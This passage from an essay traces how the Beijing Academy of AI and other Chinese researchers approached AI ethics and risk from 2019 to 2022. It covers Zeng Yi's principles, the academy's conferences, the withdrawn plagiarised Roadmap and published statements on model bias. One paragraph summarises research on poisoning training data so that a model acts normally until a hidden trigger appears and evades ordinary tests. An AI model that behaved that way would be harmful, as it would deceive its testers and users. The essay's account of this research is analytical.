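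The results on timing are less solid. The most popular date was 2050, and 89% of participants chose some date, but this includes those who chose "after 2120", which has no upper limit, so the 89% cannot be tied to any year. Zeng and Sun nevertheless compared it with an earlier survey abroad, in which 90% of AI scholars expected strong AI by around 2109, and suggested that Chinese scholars expected it later.

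The survey is good evidence that others besides Zeng worried about AGI. It also shows that people who worried usually did not oppose building it, and Zeng and Sun took the same position. They argued that researchers should start on the risks early because nobody can guarantee that solutions will be ready before strong AI arrives. They published this argument more than three months after ChatGPT's release.

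### Early concern without enforcement

The principles won some praise for looking so far ahead. TechNode found them more substantive than the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued days earlier, partly because they mentioned AGI and superintelligence. Gal overstated the case by calling their long-term outlook unique, since Zeng's own comparison had found a few earlier codes that covered AGI. Still, it was unusual in 2019 for an institution with government backing to mention superintelligence in an official text.

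The main criticism of the principles is that they had no means of enforcement. TechNode complained that there were no concrete steps for carrying them out, and found it hard to take the text seriously while the Chinese state was using AI to watch its citizens and single out ethnic minorities. MERICS also found a large gap between principles and practice, though it accepted that much of the concern for ethics was genuine. A draft pledge for the AI industry, also from May 2019, had stronger wording. Gal points out that it called on companies to carry out ethical reviews.

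Zeng's answer, as far as he gave one, was that principles are only a first layer. In his slides he places them beside laws, standards, technical guidelines and industry agreements, and according to the Cambridge centre LCFI, he was one of the main drafters of the science ministry's national principles of June 2019. This is a fair defence of the text as a contribution to national policy. It is less convincing for the academy, which could require a safety review of the models it paid for without waiting for a law.

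There is no known evidence that the centre reviewed Wudao or influenced its design. Zeng may have given unrecorded informal advice, but the academy publicised its principles so widely that it would have had good reason to publicise a review as well. Even the survey report, which thanks Huang, does not mention Wudao.

By March 2023, Zeng's biography in that report listed him as founding director of the Center for Long-term AI and no longer mentioned the academy. He later became founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. Zeng's *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024) called for joint international research on "catastrophic or existential risks". He still represented the institute in November 2026, as a co-lead of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier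 AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

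## How the academy's researchers discussed the risks of large models

From 2020 to 2022, the academy's researchers and guests discussed the dangers of AI at its conferences and in print. They talked mostly about bias, privacy and hostile attacks. Known accounts contain hardly anything about people losing control of advanced AI.

### Ethics at the conferences

The 2020 conference ran online from 21 to 24 June, a few weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference*, a short programme summary, lists five winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and more than 100 other experts. One of the 19 forums dealt with AI ethics and governance, and a closing session covered AI safety, privacy and interpretability (how well people can understand why a model gives its answers). The summary doesn't name the speakers or describe the arguments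 at either, so "safety" may have meant, for example, keeping out hackers or preventing accidents.

The 2021 conference opened with the launch of Wudao 2.0. Ding and Xiao cite the developers' comparisons with Western models as an example of national pride. Some sessions that year probably dealt with ethics, since the academy held an ethics forum in 2019, 2020 and 2022, but it is unclear which ones.

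There is a much fuller account of the 2022 forum, which the academy hosted on 1 June with Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and the Center for AI Governance. According to I-AIIG's *Advancing AI trustworthiness* (2022), Zhao Zhiyun, who headed an AI research centre at the science ministry, said that organisations around the world had released more than 100 documents on AI ethics and governance and shared a basic understanding despite different approaches to regulation. Wendell Wallach, a member of I-AIIG, compared the rules in China, the United States and the European Union. He thought China was moving fast and running large experiments that other countries could learn from.

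Chen Xiaoping, a computer scientist at the University of Science and Technology of China, came closest to addressing control when he named rationality, controllability and social impact as the main challenges. He said each needed its own approach. Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo presented a survey of how Japanese people feel about biased algorithms, and wanted users, designers and programmers to learn to recognise bias. Li Renhan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University proposed a system for evaluating AI during development. Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, ended with five suggestions, including a system for evaluation, early warning and control.

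Li's and Xue's proposals could have been useful to the academy, because a bad evaluation would give someone a reason to delay a model. But I-AIIG's account doesn't mention large models, and most of the discussion seems to have been about public policy. Three days before the forum, Tsinghua and the academy had released CogVideo, a 9-billion-parameter model that makes video from a written description. Ding and Xiao list it as the first large open-source model of its kind. Such a program raises obvious questions about fake news, but there is no record of anyone at the forum asking them.

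The academy's June 2023 conference paid particular attention to AI risks and ethics, according to *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). Speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, all known for warning about advanced AI, and the academy released Wudao 3.0 there. ChatGPT had been out for six months by then, so the programme is poor evidence of the academy's earlier views.

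### The Roadmap's chapters on risk

The academy's researchers surveyed large models in *A Roadmap for Big Model*, a paper of about 200 pages that they posted online on 26 March 2022. It covers 16 topics, from data and computing systems to protein research, and two of its chapters are about risk. Ding and Xiao presume that it was a response to a Stanford survey of August 2021 on the opportunities and risks of large models.

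Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang, Hang Su and Jun Zhu wrote chapter 11, on reliability and security, which deals mainly with deliberate attacks on models. An attacker may try to extract private information, make the model give wrong answers or stop it working. One method is to change an input so slightly that people don't notice but the model misreads it. Another is to add corrupted examples to the training data. The model may then behave normally until a certain signal appears in its input, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

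Dong and his co-authors argue that size makes these problems harder. A big model learns from too much material for anyone to inspect piece by piece, and existing defences may not work at that scale. They cite research in which larger language models leaked their training data more readily than smaller ones. They also report that an attacker needs to tamper with far less data when a model learns by matching pairs, such as pictures and captions, than when it learns from labelled examples. Wen Lan learned by matching pairs, though the chapter doesn't discuss it.

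Defences against attackers were weak even for small models. On a standard test with tiny photographs, the best systems were right less than 67% of the time when an attacker could alter the pictures slightly.

The chapter says that developers judge most big models by test scores alone, without a thorough check of security, and calls for rigorous testing before anyone uses a model where lives depend on it. Since real trials can be dangerous, it proposes simulations that search for conditions in which a system fails and estimate how likely each failure is. The Roadmap's chapter on evaluation describes the academy's own benchmark, CUGE, as a collection of 19 data sets for measuring seven kinds of ability in Chinese, and mentions no test in CUGE for security or harmful output.

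Peng Cui and five co-authors, who did not include Zeng Yi, wrote chapter 12, on governance. They define the governance of big models as "evaluating, guiding, and supervising the whole process" of making and using a model, from collecting the data to applying the finished product. Under this definition, a supervisor could step in before training starts. They also say that governance should promote innovation, and that its main aim is to balance development and security, which depend on each other. This is true in general but gives no guidance when the two conflict, for example when a worrying test result suggests delaying a launch.

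They then set more specific goals. Security here mostly means keeping data confidential and intact, and giving the state control over data that affects national security. Interpretability means that users should be able to understand and challenge an automated decision. Fairness means that a model should not favour or disadvantage people because of traits such as sex or race. A robust model keeps working on data unlike its training data. Accountability includes responsible innovation, the prevention of misuse and the "controllability" of the model.

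The chapter's most useful warning is that a hidden fault in a base model can survive when developers adapt the model to other uses. Cui and his co-authors therefore call a pre-trained model "a single point of failure for all downstream applications". The academy wanted others to build on Wudao, so by this argument it had more reason than most laboratories to test its models before release.

The open problems at the end of the chapter are mostly technical. Researchers did not know how to remove one person's data from a large trained model efficiently, or how to give strong privacy guarantees without making the model noticeably worse. Making a model fair with respect to one trait could reduce its accuracy or harm people with another trait. On governance, Cui and his co-authors want governments, laboratories, users and outside organisations to cooperate, and ethical norms to be part of the design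 from the start. They would let developers try new uses that stayed above a "safety bottom line", but the chapter doesn't explain who would set this line or what should happen to a model that fell below it.

Neither chapter discusses people losing control of an advanced system, or a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend. The academy had encouraged research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence in its 2019 principles, but the governance chapter takes its guidance from the science ministry's principles of the same year, which Zeng had also helped to draft.

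The chapters' examples come mainly from American models. Cui and his co-authors report, for instance, that GPT-3 associated 83% of 388 occupations more with men than with women. Neither chapter contains a comparable test of Wudao.

### Plagiarism and withdrawal

On 8 April 2022 Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning, reported that parts of the Roadmap came from other people's papers. In *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research* (2022), he wrote that one of his co-authors found some of the text familiar while reading the Roadmap. It included several paragraphs from their paper on removing duplicates from training data. They then used that paper's software to look for more copying.

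Carlini had already collected almost every paper accepted at the leading machine-learning conferences. He searched them for runs of at least ten words that the Roadmap shared with exactly one earlier paper. Limiting matches to one paper excluded stock wording such as copyright notices. He checked the worst cases by hand and left out those where the two papers shared an author. He found copying from at least a dozen other papers. There may have been more, because his collection did not include papers that had only appeared as preprints.

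Two of the copied passages are about risk. One concerns models that memorise private details such as phone numbers. Carlini's team had written "we show" that over 1% of the data most models produce is memorised training data. The Roadmap repeats the sentence without the percent sign and keeps "we show", which makes the finding appear to be the Roadmap's own. The other passage, in the governance chapter, is about bias that remains in whole sentences after researchers remove it from individual words, because of how the words combine. Someone made small changes to this passage, such as replacing "unbalanced" with "imbalanced".

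The post drew far more readers than Carlini expected, and on 12 April he added a note asking them not to turn the affair into a witch hunt. He wrote that he did not know what had happened among the 100 authors. Junior researchers might have thought that a citation allowed them to copy, or felt pressure to deliver on time, and their seniors might not have recognised the text. He also said that roughly 1% of accepted papers contain a larger share of copied text. Ding and Xiao mention that journalists suspected senior researchers of handing the work to graduate students and giving them as little as a week to write a section.

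The technology site Leiphone, cited by Ding and Xiao, reported that the academy acknowledged wrongdoing and passed the case to outside experts. Sha Yuan, a co-author, withdrew the Roadmap on 20 April.

The copying makes the Roadmap weaker evidence of what Chinese researchers thought. A copied paragraph shows that someone considered the topic worth including, but not that they had thought about it much, let alone that the professors in charge of building models agreed. The passages on state control of data and on development and security are probably more informative, since they don't read like summaries of foreign technical papers. But Carlini's search cannot confirm that they are original, because he compared the Roadmap only with machine learning papers.

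Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI, wrote in issue 290 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2022), that the Roadmap's content was much like that of the Stanford survey. He was more interested in who had signed it, so his conclusion doesn't depend on who wrote which sentence. He contrasted the West, where private companies built most large models and academics criticised them, with the Roadmap, in which researchers with government backing, many of whom had already built large models, said they intended to build very big ones.

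Clark expected the academy, with its links to government and universities, to spread its models widely through Chinese AI. He called the implications for safety and for China's AI industry "vast" but did not say what they were. Wider access would let more people look for faults in a model, but those faults would also end up in more products.

### Ethics in the papers on 26 models

Ding and Xiao's study is a better guide to the builders because it covers what the builders wrote about their own models. Ding and Xiao chose 26 models, mainly by parameter count and training compute, and read the papers and announcements about them. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and followed discussions in the press, on WeChat and on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. For 12 of the 26 models, the paper or official announcement discussed an ethical or governance issue.

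This went against a common view abroad. In 2021 Clark wrote that the paper on one of these models did not discuss bias or ethics, and that this was typical of Chinese research organisations. Still, 12 out of 26 papers is a modest number, given that a paper apparently needed only to raise an issue to count. Ding and Xiao warn against taking such statements at face value, but see them as a sign of growing awareness among Chinese academics.

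Bias was one of the three main concerns. Inspur's researchers were unusually frank about it in their paper on Yuan 1.0, which included discriminatory answers from their own model. When testers gave the model opinions about traditional patriarchy, it replied that female fertility was the basis of women's social status. The researchers admitted that a user could steer even an unbiased model into such answers, because it imitates the user's style.

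The papers on the second Wen Lan and on Alibaba's M6-10T warned about misuse, especially fake news. Alibaba's team had tried to remove hate speech, terrorism and pornography from the training data but conceded that some usually remains. They recommended limiting access to models whose training data did not come from commonly used public collections.

The third concern was environmental harm. Inspur, Baidu and Alibaba all described ways of training with less computation or lower emissions. This concern was probably the easiest to act on, because saving electricity also saves money.

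Wen Lan is the only model with the Wudao name that Ding and Xiao discuss as an example, and the academy is not listed as one of its developers. Wen Lan's developers acknowledged that a model is likely to learn prejudices from its data, but they left most of their web data unedited. Some of the academy's own nine models may be among the 12, but Ding and Xiao quote nothing from them on ethics.

### Access rules and the "arms race"

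In January 2023 Ding and Xiao applied to use the four Chinese models or platforms then open to the public: Yuan 1.0, Baidu's Wenxin, the academy's Wudao platform and GLM-130B. All four had the usual terms, which forbade users to generate harmful content and freed the developers from responsibility for what the models produced. Applicants for Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B also had to describe their background and plans. The Wudao platform had no similar screening.

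Ding and Xiao think concern about misuse probably explains such restrictions. This would also explain why the academy's rules differed, because the academy could presumably block a user from its platform but could not take back a downloaded copy of GLM-130B. However, screening users does not make the model safer. The applications came after ChatGPT's release, so the rules may have been different earlier, though the Wudao platform's user agreement appears to date from May 2021.

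In an official video from 2021, an expert at the academy said that, as a leader in Chinese AI, it had a "duty" to release language models "under China's discourse leadership". The expert, whom Ding and Xiao do not name, noted that people in China could not use GPT-3 and warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models became a strategic resource. The expert also compared the development of language models to "an arms race in AI".

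One speaker does not represent the whole academy, but this thinking makes caution harder, because people who believe they are in a race tend to see a delay for testing as a loss for their country. The expert also treated OpenAI's restrictions only as a threat, although restricting access was one of the few safeguards that Chinese developers themselves used.

### A more critical paper from Shanghai

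In September 2022, five months after the Roadmap was withdrawn, Teng, Wang and Wang, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, published a sharper analysis, *Ethics and governance of general models*. They also write of an "arms race", but they criticize it for its environmental damage. Their source is an industry report that the academy itself published in 2021, with Huang Tiejun as first author.

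Some of the academy's researchers warn, as the Roadmap does, that products built on a general model inherit its flaws. They also raise the problem of emergence. Developers don't design a large model's abilities one by one, and training can produce some that nobody expected. Following the American researcher Jacob Steinhardt, they write that adding parameters can make a model behave in qualitatively different ways, and that new abilities may bring new risks. This is closer to the worries of AI safety researchers than anything in the Roadmap's two chapters on risk, though they do not discuss AI that escapes human control.

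Teng and colleagues divide the risks into those from algorithms, data and computing power. They discuss rare events under algorithms, using traffic lights as an example. Driving on green is nearly always safe, but a driver who relies on it will crash if another car runs the red light. They object that most developers combine many safety requirements into one overall score, which can hide such cases. They cover privacy, bias and abusive language under data. On computing power, they point out that rich countries get most of the benefit from large models, while poorer ones suffer most from climate change.

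They also go further than the Roadmap on who should judge a model. They describe how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and at first reviewed every use of GPT-3. They accept that these measures reduce risk, but argue that the review becomes less effective if the company providing the model has a monopoly on it. They recommend ethics committees with members from several disciplines, transparent rules and third-party review.

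The paper does not apply any of this to Shanghai AI Laboratory's own vision model, Shusheng. It cites Shusheng's 99.7% accuracy in recognising types of flowers after only two training examples, but its examples of biased or easily fooled models come from OpenAI and Google.
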